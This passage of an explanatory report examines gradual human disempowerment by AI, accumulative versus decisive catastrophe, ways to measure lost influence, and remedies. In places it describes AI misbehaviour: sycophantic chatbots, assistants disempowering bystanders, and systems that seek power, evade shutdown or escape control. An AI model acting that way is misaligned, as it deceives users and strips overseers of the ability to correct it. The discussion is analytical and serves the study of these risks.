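Even if citizens lost power because governments no longer needed them, Davidson doubts that the people at the top would lose it too. By his count, only dozens of people control the leading governments and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would be warned before they lost control and would have strong reason to make a deal. They would also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation much easier in a prisoner's dilemma because anyone who cheats can be punished later.

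Kulveit doubts that the people who head institutions are really in charge. He compares them to the British king, in whose name the state does much of its work, and expects AI in government to serve institutions rather than their nominal heads. If the AI serves the state as a whole, the government's leaders may end up approving decisions they had no part in. If it serves the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, which other parts of the state and the public would resist. Davidson asked why leaders would not foresee their loss of control and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

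A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly or gradually. The English beheaded Charles I in 1649 and overthrew James II in 1688, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. This history supports Davidson's view, since rulers with real power usually notice when somebody is taking it away. Kulveit's point is more convincing for ordinary ministers, who already depend on officials for most of what they know. The minister in the invented benefits office could give any order but could not tell whether the system's explanation was right.

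Leaders might also understand the danger and accept it. A ruler might agree to an arrangement that keeps him powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI can do as it likes. If his rivals accept similar deals and gain an advantage, he may have to do the same to avoid losing power much sooner.

The public may not stay passive either. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and his co-authors count only the feedback that makes things worse, and leave out conflict and collective action. He points out that people act on what they expect to happen. If customers expect a sound bank to fail and withdraw their money, it does fail. In the same way, the belief that AI will soon make people unnecessary could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", long before AI can replace them.

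Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and resist, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is probably right that people are unlikely to lose their influence without serious opposition. But the opposition could still lose, and a government that had already automated its police might respond to unrest by taking away more of people's influence.

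### Is it bad to hand decisions to AI?

Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is a loss. He argues that people are often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent, and that an AI that was better in all these respects could get them more of what they want. He compares leaving big decisions to humans in such a world to leaving them to a ten-year-old, and thinks that refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake.

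Kulveit replied that it matters whom the AI is aligned to. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates this problem using simulations in which an AI assistant helps one person while a bystander shares the same small world. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to work out and serve its user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the worlds the researchers generated. When it tried to give its user as many options as possible, the figure was 27%. The simulations show that an AI can serve one person faithfully and still leave somebody else worse off, but these toy worlds have no laws, so the percentages don't indicate how often this would happen in a real society.

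People could also lose influence while keeping their jobs. Sharma and colleagues describe how teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone because the teams are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. For example, a publisher's ten editors might approve whatever their AI recommends. The employment figures would not change, but the editors would have much less influence over what people read.

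Whether to hand over a decision should probably depend on whether people could take it back. Davidson's case for handing over control is strong if they could, and if they could tell when they needed to. It is weaker if Sahoo is right that institutions eventually lose the ability to make the decisions they delegate.

Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "aligned". Kulveit considers AI aligned in the ordinary sense if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything terrible. He thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen with such AI, but agrees that it would not happen if AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Davidson replied that even if AI met only the lower standard, he would worry far less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

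Davidson also doubts that AI would stay at a middling level of alignment for long. If it were reasonably well aligned, people could have millions of copies work on improving alignment, each thinking over a hundred times faster than a human. This approach might fail if alignment gets harder as AI takes on more complex work. It also wouldn't settle whose wishes the AI should follow, which isn't a technical question.

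### Davidson's strongest version of the argument

After making these objections, Davidson tried to make the best case he could for everyone losing influence. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they use some of the resources they manage for purposes that are worthless to people. Owners who use these systems still do better than owners who don't, so the systems spread.

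People then come to believe things that justify what they are doing, such as that AI has a right to pursue its own preferences, or that nobody needs to care what happens in 20 years. They choose AI that agrees with them and take warnings as insults. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that keeps more than 99% of the value. Governments can't agree to stop because each would want its own AI to inspect the other side's, and neither will let in an AI it hasn't been able to inspect.

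Davidson considers this a coherent threat but thinks such large changes are unlikely. He argues that big cultural shifts often happen because an older generation dies, and that with such advanced technology the older generation might not die.

Davidson then asked whether the same thing could happen even if researchers had solved the technical alignment problem. Companies might be able to build truthful AI but decide not to sell it, because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes the companies look bad. Eventually, even the people running the companies might have no AI that would warn them. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still doubted it, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and employees would want truthful AI for themselves.

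Some evidence supports the premise about flattery. In studies by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, for example, participants preferred sycophantic AI. But someone who wants to feel understood after a quarrel may still insist on accurate advice about losing control of a company, and the studies did not test anything like that.

### Most people, or everybody

Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Andrew Critch is far more pessimistic. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. Both figures are personal judgements, and there is little evidence to settle the disagreement.

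The argument is much stronger as a claim about most people than as a claim about everyone. If AI does nearly all the work, people who own little will lose most of their bargaining power as workers, taxpayers and customers. None of Davidson's objections rules this out, and he regards it as a real risk. Owners and leaders would lose their influence too only if their AI failed to serve them in ways they couldn't detect or correct, or if they ignored honest warnings or accepted the loss for short-term gains. These outcomes are possible, but they don't follow just from people no longer being needed.

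The difference matters because a few people who still controlled the AI could choose to share its benefits, and others could try to persuade or force them to. Neither would be possible if nobody controlled the AI.

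## How slow harms could add up to a catastrophe

Losing influence is one way slow changes could end in disaster. Many smaller harms, such as news that nobody trusts, graduates without work and offices whose staff no longer understand the rules, could also combine to leave a society too weak to survive a shock it would once have recovered from.

Most of this literature is concerned with existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of nearly everything humanity could have become. The philosopher Toby Ord named three forms in 2020: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia, according to a review of his book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The number of deaths doesn't determine whether a catastrophe is existential. Grey and Segerie class the Black Death as catastrophic, not existential, because Europe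 recovered. A world government that nobody could ever remove might count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed very few people.

### A single moment or a long decline

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". In the best-known AI example of such an event, someone tells an AI far more capable than any human to make paperclips, and it turns the world's resources, including people, into paperclips. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this kind of story the decisive hypothesis and proposes an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions from AI wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

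Kasirzadeh describes the process in four stages. First, AI causes a disturbance in one place, such as a wave of job losses. The disturbance then spreads to whatever depends on that place. Different disturbances start to make each other worse, as when a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance. Finally, resilience falls below a threshold, and even a modest shock is enough to cause a catastrophe. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a serious problem.

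Kasirzadeh disagrees with Ord less than it seems. The research group Convergence Analysis points out that Ord also accepts that catastrophes can be slow. He thinks climate change could pass a point of no return long before the worst damage occurs, and that humanity could lose its potential without any visible disaster, much as a child whose parents decide not to educate them loses potential without immediate suffering. Kulveit and colleagues note that Nick Bostrom described a slow "whimper" in 2002. The newer part of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that ordinary social harms from many AI systems, none of them superintelligent, could be enough to lead to catastrophe, because the outcome of a shock depends on the condition society is in when it arrives.

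### Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment that she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of the risks in it (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic trouble and rights violations). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Fakes and personalised propaganda make sensible public debate nearly impossible.
2. Criminals break into household devices, from fridges to mirrors, and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs.
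3. Democracies and dictatorships alike watch almost everybody, and people start to censor themselves.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and billions of people lose electricity.
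6. Markets crash and riots begin. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail.
7. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The story shows how seemingly unrelated harms could combine. The distrust in step 1 does little damage until step 6, when people need to believe an emergency announcement.

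The scenario could illustrate the hypothesis better, though. A blackout across three continents is more than a modest shock and would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Much of the scenario is also deliberate misuse, including the propaganda, the germs and the cyberattack. The indirect effects, such as unemployment and dependence on AI, mainly make the damage harder to contain. The last step is the least developed, because Kasirzadeh says recovery would be extremely hard but doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

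### The same shocks, with and without recovery

An invented example shows why the interaction between harms matters. Three countries each start with 100 points of working services, such as power, hospitals and courts. Each suffers five shocks that destroy 20 points apiece. Below 40 points, a country has too few working services to repair the broken ones, so it collapses.

The first column of results is for a country that repairs all the damage before the next shock. The second is for a country that repairs 15 points after every shock. The third is for a country where each shock also damages the means of repair, so it regains 15 points after the first shock, 10 after the second, 5 after the third and nothing after the fourth.

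| After shock | Full repair | Partial repair | Repair gets weaker each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 75 | 75 |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| 4 | 80 | 65 | 50 |
| 5 | 80 | 60 | 30 |

The fifth shock is no bigger than the first, but it destroys the last country. Journalists there would probably blame the fifth shock, although the same event would have done little harm to the country with full repair. The country with partial repair is also declining, but it would collapse only at the tenth such shock. After two shocks, nobody could have told these two countries apart by their scores.

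The example assumes that a threshold exists and that AI weakens the means of repair, but Kasirzadeh needs to show both. It shows only that if both are true, shocks of a kind that a country had survived before could cause a collapse.

### Worse, stuck or lost for good

People often confuse three very different outcomes. Suppose a country lets AI run its electricity grid, and the service gets worse.

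- A worse society: blackouts are more common than they used to be, but engineers can still run the grid by hand, and parliament can order them to.
- A society that can't correct itself: those engineers have retired, and parliament can't tell whose advice to believe. Everybody wants the grid fixed and nobody there knows how. Foreign engineers might, however, and so might today's schoolchildren in fifteen years.
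- A permanent loss: nobody anywhere can fix it, and nobody will ever be able to learn.

Much of the evidence in this report is about the first outcome. The benefits office that could not decide a claim without its system is a small-scale example of the second.

Even a very long decline may not be permanent. Greece lost the use of writing when its palace societies collapsed around 1200 BC, and regained it about four centuries later by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. A Greek in 900 BC who knew about the old script would have had good reason to think writing was gone forever. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) similarly argues that people living just after a future worldwide dictatorship took power might think it highly likely to last, but could not be certain.

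### What could make a loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a demanding standard for claiming that a harm is permanent. In their failure-mode analysis, they break each route to disaster into steps and ask what could stop it at each one. They count three endpoints as existential: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. Disempowerment counts as permanent only if humanity loses both meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Handing many decisions to AI doesn't qualify while people can still change its goals or replace it. Failure to recover by some date doesn't qualify either, since recovery might come later.

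They also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it turns out to be permanent:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance of avoiding all three endpoints once a catastrophe has happened. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and Q is 95%. The first part is then 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance that people lose their influence for good without any catastrophe, the total is 1.5%.

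Sienicki and Sienicki make clear that the formula is only bookkeeping, but it is useful. Raising Q from 95% to 97.5% would reduce the first part as much as halving the chance of a catastrophe, so spare communication networks and people who can work without AI might be as valuable as prevention. We also can't infer Q from evidence that AI could cause a terrible crisis.

One way a harm could become permanent is lock-in, which makes an early choice hard to reverse because so much comes to depend on it. Jedlička gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails, which a British law of 1846 and the American Civil War helped to settle. But lock-in usually makes a change expensive rather than impossible. In 1886, railways in the American South converted thousands of miles of track to a new gauge in about two days.

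Lost knowledge is a stronger candidate, but people would have to lose it everywhere, because books, recordings, older workers and countries that never gave up a skill can all preserve it. Physical damage could last longer. For example, Greaves mentions extreme climate change that permanently reduces how many people the Earth can support.

The most convincing way for slow harms to become a catastrophe is for something to actively prevent recovery. Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, the army refused to shoot or another country intervened. A worldwide government with AI police would have no foreign enemies and no army that might refuse orders, and it might survive its leader's death if the AI kept enforcing the same rules. AI systems that had escaped human control could block recovery similarly.

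Slow harms such as deskilling and distrust don't obviously cause a permanent loss, because they leave behind people who would like to recover and have something to learn from. On present evidence, they are more likely to contribute to such a loss than to cause it alone. They could contribute by making people less able to resist whoever or whatever would impose it.

### Would societies recover?

History gives some reason for optimism. People have recovered from plagues, world wars and the fall of empires. Grey and Segerie note that some have argued an irrecoverable collapse, though possible, is extremely unlikely. Sienicki and Sienicki point to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as fields where institutions learned to manage serious hazards.

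Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were much less connected. The Greeks could relearn writing from the Phoenicians, but a worldwide collapse might leave no intact society to learn from. Her example of how fast a shock can spread is COVID-19, which quickly grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. But the pandemic also counts against her argument, because the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and had more than made up the loss by the end of 2021.

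Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios leave out resistance applies to Kasirzadeh too. Jedlička's precedents include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The workers threatened today are often highly skilled, which may help them resist. But the Luddites didn't stop the machines, and resistance can make things worse, as in Kasirzadeh's example of surveillance. A society might also adapt too slowly, if the hazards grow faster than its ability to deal with them.

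### Could the harms cancel out?

Some harms may also offset others. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people distrust what AI produces yet depend on it for nearly everything, but distrust might slow the dependence. A public that had seen too many fakes might refuse to let AI run its hospitals. AI helps defenders as well as attackers find security flaws. Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so they may not all be fragile at the same time.

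The best reply is that harms can share a cause. Suppose a country has a major blackout in one year out of ten and a banking crisis in one year out of ten. If they are unrelated, both happen in the same year about once a century. If the grid and the banks rely on the same AI model and its failures cause both crises, they happen together once a decade. Sienicki and Sienicki show that the average total loss is the sum of the two average losses in either case, provided that each loss stays the same size. But a country that can handle only one crisis at a time is in far more danger in the second case. An analyst who studied the grid and the banks separately would miss this added danger.

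Nobody knows whether the reinforcing or the offsetting effects are larger. The balance probably varies by country, and a country can improve its odds of avoiding a catastrophe by not running everything on the same few models.

### Has anyone measured a threshold?

Nobody has measured the threshold on which the accumulative hypothesis depends. Kasirzadeh says evaluating thresholds is beyond the scope of her paper and calls for simulations and better monitoring. She draws on studies of systems such as power grids, financial markets and the climate, which can fail suddenly after a small disturbance. Unlike a power grid, a society has members who can see trouble coming and change how it works. Sienicki and Sienicki offer an equation in which risk rises steeply as several factors combine, but they say they have not fitted it to any data.

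Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that her model is too complex to be useful, and answers that its complexity is an advantage because the world is complex too. That is a fair reason to study how harms interact, but it doesn't show that they lead to collapse. She also writes that there is "no inherent reason" to think her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. This may be true, but it doesn't establish how likely either hypothesis is.

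### Is every social problem then existential?

If small harms can add up to the end of civilisation, then the word "existential" might apply even to trivial problems such as potholes. Convergence Analysis warns against using the word for anything less than the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential. Greaves shows that it is too loose to define an existential catastrophe as any event that brings about such a loss. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across the road, and through a long chain of accidents this leads to a worldwide dictatorship a century later. Under that definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe.

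Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications and limits her claim to "critically significant" ones, but without a measured threshold it is hard to tell which risks those are. A better test is how much a problem raises the chance of a permanent loss. Ord calls a problem that raises this chance an existential risk factor, and his main example is war between great powers. The test would exclude potholes but could include public distrust that would cripple the response to a pandemic.

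Slow harms can be worth preventing even if they never threaten civilisation. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use "accumulative" in a weaker sense that includes such harms. Their example is an AI assistant whose answers about a quarrel are each acceptable but might gradually make a person less able to trust others.

### What would tell the two hypotheses apart

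Li and colleagues point out that the hypotheses are compatible, because accumulated harm could help cause a sudden catastrophe. A distrustful society with weak institutions might fail to stop a dangerous AI that a healthier one would have caught. But the hypotheses make different predictions about what matters most.

If the decisive hypothesis is right, the danger depends mainly on what the most capable AI systems can do and whether people can control them, and good schools and trusted newspapers would do little to reduce it. Evidence for the hypothesis would include systems that could defeat the defences of a well-run country, or that evade shutdown even when competent people try to stop them.

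If the accumulative hypothesis is right, later shocks should do more damage than earlier ones of the same size, and countries should take longer to recover from them. Researchers could compare how long similar towns take to restore services after similar power cuts, and whether the towns that depend most on AI are getting slower. They could also check whether failures in banks, hospitals and power grids increasingly happen together. Recovery times that stayed the same or got shorter as AI spread would count against the hypothesis.

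Such comparisons would be difficult because towns that depend heavily on AI may differ from others in wealth or in the age of their power lines. Li and colleagues warn of a similar problem in studies of isolated people who use AI assistants.

Even good data on recovery times would be weak evidence about whether a global catastrophe would be permanent. A town that restores its power in three days can get engineers and spare parts from the rest of the country, but no outside help would be available if the whole world had lost power.

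## Whether the effects can be measured and corrected in time

Researchers can measure how quickly a town recovers only after something has gone wrong there. AI companies test their models before release, but these tests can't reveal most indirect effects, because the effects depend on how many people use a model, for how long and in what setting.

Testing a model's outputs can miss effects that depend on how many people use it, for how long, and in what roles. Suppose a model that writes condolence letters passes a company's test because every letter is kind and accurate. If everyone in a village uses it, rather than just one person, letters no longer show that the sender took any trouble, and bereaved families stop keeping them. A man who uses the model for twenty years may never learn what to say at a funeral, which matters more if he is a priest.

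Tests even miss some harms that arise within a single conversation. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that AI systems that each behave well can still cause harm when they interact with each other, with people and with institutions, so checking one model is not enough. He also points out that AI can change the values people later use to judge it. If people come to think that writing your own condolence letter is eccentric, a survey of their opinions will not show a loss.

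Companies usually combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. According to Bengio and colleagues, this mainly helps against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less against what they call systemic risks, which include most indirect effects. This is probably because each safeguard stops something, such as a dangerous request or a faulty answer, and the village example has nothing of that kind to stop.

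Studying real use after release works better, but it needs data that companies rarely share. Sharma and colleagues could do this kind of study because they had access to Anthropic's records. The evidence also arrives late, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may get stuck with a policy that doesn't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to tell a short-term adjustment from a lasting change, especially in children.

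### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much influence people still have, so that societies could detect a decline early.

| Area | Some of the proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of economic output, counted separately from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; how much AI systems spend without supervision |
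| Culture | The share of popular content made mainly by AI; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; how well AI can move people emotionally or invent ideologies |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces; how far voting and other democratic methods still affect what happens |

They also want to track how influence passes between these areas, for example through AI's role in lobbying. Some of the raw data exist, but *The Agentic Economy* (2026) notes that figures on AI investment, companies' use of AI, robots, electricity and jobs come from separate sets of statistics, and that no single indicator measures the whole change.

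Combining everything into one score would require somebody to judge first which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, as Sienicki and Sienicki note about the scale they use as shorthand, which runs from 0 (no meaningful human influence) to 1 (strong influence). A single score could also miss the concentration of influence, because a country's score could stay the same while influence passed from a million people to a hundred.

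### Who decides in a company?

To measure the share of major decisions made by AI, researchers would need a definition of "major", a sample of companies willing to open their records, and a way to tell who really decided. The last is the hardest. If an AI recommends an answer each time a hotel chain's directors decide where to build or whom to dismiss, it is hard to tell whether the directors or the AI made the decision.

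| Decisions out of 40 | First year | Fifth year, if the directors simply defer | Fifth year, if the AI has learned what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by the directors | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Recommendation changed by the directors | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Directors would have chosen differently on their own | 12 | 12 | 1 |

Counting signatures would suggest that people make every decision in all three cases. Counting how often the directors change the AI's recommendations would show a difference by the fifth year, but not whether the directors had stopped thinking or the AI had become better at anticipating their choices. To find out, the directors would have to write down their own choice before seeing the AI's, at least for a random sample of decisions. Even if this showed that they were deferring to the AI, deferring might be wise if the AI's choices were better.

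The measure can also exaggerate AI's influence. If the AI sets thousands of room prices a day within limits the directors chose, counting each price as a decision would make the directors look powerless.

### How complicated is the law?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the rules. Since laws are public, researchers could easily count their words, exceptions and references to other laws, and compare the totals over decades.

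Laws were growing long before AI could draft them. In 2012 the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the US tax agency, put the US tax code at almost four million words. Further growth would therefore be little evidence of AI's effect unless it was much faster than before. Measuring length would also miss laws that are short but opaque. Nobody could work out what they were owed from a law saying that benefits "shall be paid as the system determines".

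A better test would have officials and ordinary citizens apply the law to some real cases without AI. In the invented benefits office, such a test would have shown the officials' loss of understanding years before the minister asked about the widow. It would cost more than counting words, and agencies might not want to publish the results.

### Act now, or wait and see?

Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that work on sudden risks should come first. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful people or AI systems will be pushing to make it happen. Slow harms leave time to understand what is going wrong, and people will have better AI to help them respond. If everybody were losing influence, they would all have a very strong reason to solve the problem.

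The opposing view is that people are also losing the ability to notice and respond to these effects. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment may both undermine the usual ways societies correct their course and cause harms that are hard even to recognise. The short-sighted governments that Sahoo describes, for example, would send emergency relief when an industry visibly collapsed but overlook people slowly losing their role in the economy.

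For example, a region's local newspapers might close one by one. Anyone could count the closures, but the reporters who would have noticed that the council had stopped publishing its accounts would have lost their jobs. Davidson might reply that AI could read the accounts instead, but that would work only if the council released them and residents trusted the AI's findings.

Neither side has much data. Bengio and colleagues call the idea that individual losses of autonomy could build up and cross a threshold for society "highly speculative". Davidson's argument is reasonable advice for researchers who could otherwise work on preventing a coup, but weaker advice for everyone else, because a teacher or government statistician who puts off work on slow harms is unlikely to spend the time on AI takeover.

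Some work is urgent even if the harm develops slowly. Nobody in 2036 will be able to find out how well doctors worked without AI in 2026 unless somebody measures it now. Measuring such things and keeping some people in practice costs fairly little, and both are easy to stop if the worry proves mistaken. The case for delay is stronger for expensive changes that would be hard to undo, such as rebuilding the tax system around AI.

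### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect societies to have more time than many AI researchers think. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity. In a talk of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan separates four stages: a new method (such as a language model), products that use it (an AI code editor), early adoption (a person using the editor to build a simple app), and the wider adaptation of society.

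In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that AI helps or harms people when they use it, so there are many chances to intervene after a company has developed it. They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities advance rapidly, so the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 don't refute this view. When other forecasters asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would be much like 2025.

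They are less confident about which social effects will appear, and write that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers. They therefore favour resilience, the ability to adapt to harms that nobody foresaw, over trying to prevent every harm in advance. They originally recommended resilience for possible catastrophes but have since said that it matters for diffuse risks too.

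The adoption figures for 2026 partly support them. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that 62% of Americans surveyed in May used generative AI. Nearly 90% of those users did so weekly, but only a quarter, or roughly one American in six, did so daily. The Pew survey described earlier found somewhat more daily use. Two surveys of use at work show a rise towards 50%, but a third shows a fall.

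Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, and 70% used generative AI in at least one part of their business. An organisation counts as using AI even if only one department has a chatbot. Use of agents was still at an early stage. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab, senior executives in seven countries told researchers in mid-2026 that they expected little further spread, and on balance only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

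AI has reached a great many people quickly, but most of them use it lightly, and companies have been slower to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted roughly this, though it is too early to judge their forecast for 2027. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiment in which AI beat elite debaters makes that harder to believe, although it measured political opinions and so didn't test the prediction directly.

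Slow adoption is also less reassuring about indirect effects than about direct ones such as mass unemployment, because some indirect effects require very little use of AI. If every gardener on a forum asks a chatbot one question a week instead of posting it, the forum closes. Stack Overflow's decline, for example, began soon after ChatGPT's release, when hardly any company had reorganised its work around AI.

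*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is a fair point about the long run, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework may eventually need revision. A review on the legal site Jotwell adds that their essay's case against aggressive AI safety laws doesn't extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. People who expect AI to spread slowly can therefore support many of the remedies below.

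### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Effect it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice and assessment | People losing skills | Slower work, year after year |
| AI designed to teach | Newcomers never gaining skills | Teachers' time, and learners who would rather have the answer |
| A right to a human decision | Institutions that nobody can argue with | Trained staff and longer waits |
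| Records of content origin | Doubt about genuine recordings | Less privacy, and suspicion of honest files without a record |
| Public ownership or income schemes | Lost wages and bargaining power | Very large sums, and dependence on the state |
| Limits on delegation | Loss of influence over decisions | Lost benefits, and an advantage for rivals without limits |

The largest experiment so far aims to have pupils practise without AI. In September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI through eighth grade, when they are about 13 or 14 (News 12, *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI*, 2026). It covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's pupils. There are exceptions for tools that help children with disabilities or those learning English, and high schools can make limited use of AI for subjects such as "AI literacy"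 (Gould, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, 2026). Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils the same month (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, 2026).

There are no results yet, and they may be hard to interpret when they come. New York banned AI in all the younger classes at once, so the city has no similar pupils who kept using it for comparison. It could have learned more by starting the ban in half of its schools. The ban applies in the classroom, so children can still have a chatbot write their essays at home. Taitt notes in *No AI until high school* that the ban also covers AI tutors, so pupils lose both the kind of tool that helped in Sierra Leone and the kind that gave Turkish pupils the answers.

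For adults, employers could require practice without AI. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant autopilot use doesn't maintain their skills. Three years later government auditors found that the regulator still had no adequate way to check those skills. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too much on AI. For example, a translation bureau might plant ten mistakes in an AI draft and count how many its translators catch. But making people work without AI gives up some of its benefits, and workers may resist because AI is convenient.

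**AI designed to teach** has better evidence, since the trials described earlier found gains when a teacher decided how students would use it. Schools can't expect those gains just from buying the software, because it may go largely unused, as the tutor in Tennessee did.

**A right to a human decision** already exists in part. Since 2018, EU data protection law has restricted important decisions that a computer makes alone. Where the law allows them, people can usually ask for a human to step in. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that even a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But the human may add very little. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. The right is worth most where staff can still decide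 a case without the computer, which takes practice. In its tenth year, the benefits office would have nobody who knew how to do this for an applicant who demanded a human decision.

**Records of content origin** are signed notes attached to a photograph or video that show which camera or program made it and who has edited it since. They could weaken the liar's dividend, because a politician would find it harder to dismiss a video as fake if its record were unbroken. But they only help if they survive publication. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a record of its origin to eight social media platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was fake. Records can also endanger honest people. A worker who secretly films a safety violation may have to choose between keeping a record that could help identify her and removing it, which makes the video look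 suspicious.

**Income schemes** have been tested in good trials, but these can't show whether people would keep any influence over their government once nobody needed their work. From 2020, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group who received $50 a month, which suggests that most people don't stop working when they get a modest income. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost more than $3 trillion a year, over half of what the federal government collects. Public ownership of AI companies could supply some of the money and give citizens a legal claim to it, though a government could still cut the payments, as Alaska has done with its oil dividend.

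**Limits on delegation** forbid AI from making certain decisions, even if it would make them well. According to Taitt, New York's policy lets teachers use approved AI to plan lessons and translate materials, but not to grade work, counsel pupils in crisis or write special education plans. In 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy on its own. This protects patients from bad advice but may leave some with no help at all, because human therapists are expensive.

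Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of property, and taxing AI revenue to support human work in important industries. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by keeping a limit, the stronger their incentive to get around it. Limits also work poorly if only some countries adopt them. For example, a bank that has to wait for a person to approve every loan may lose customers to a foreign bank that doesn't.
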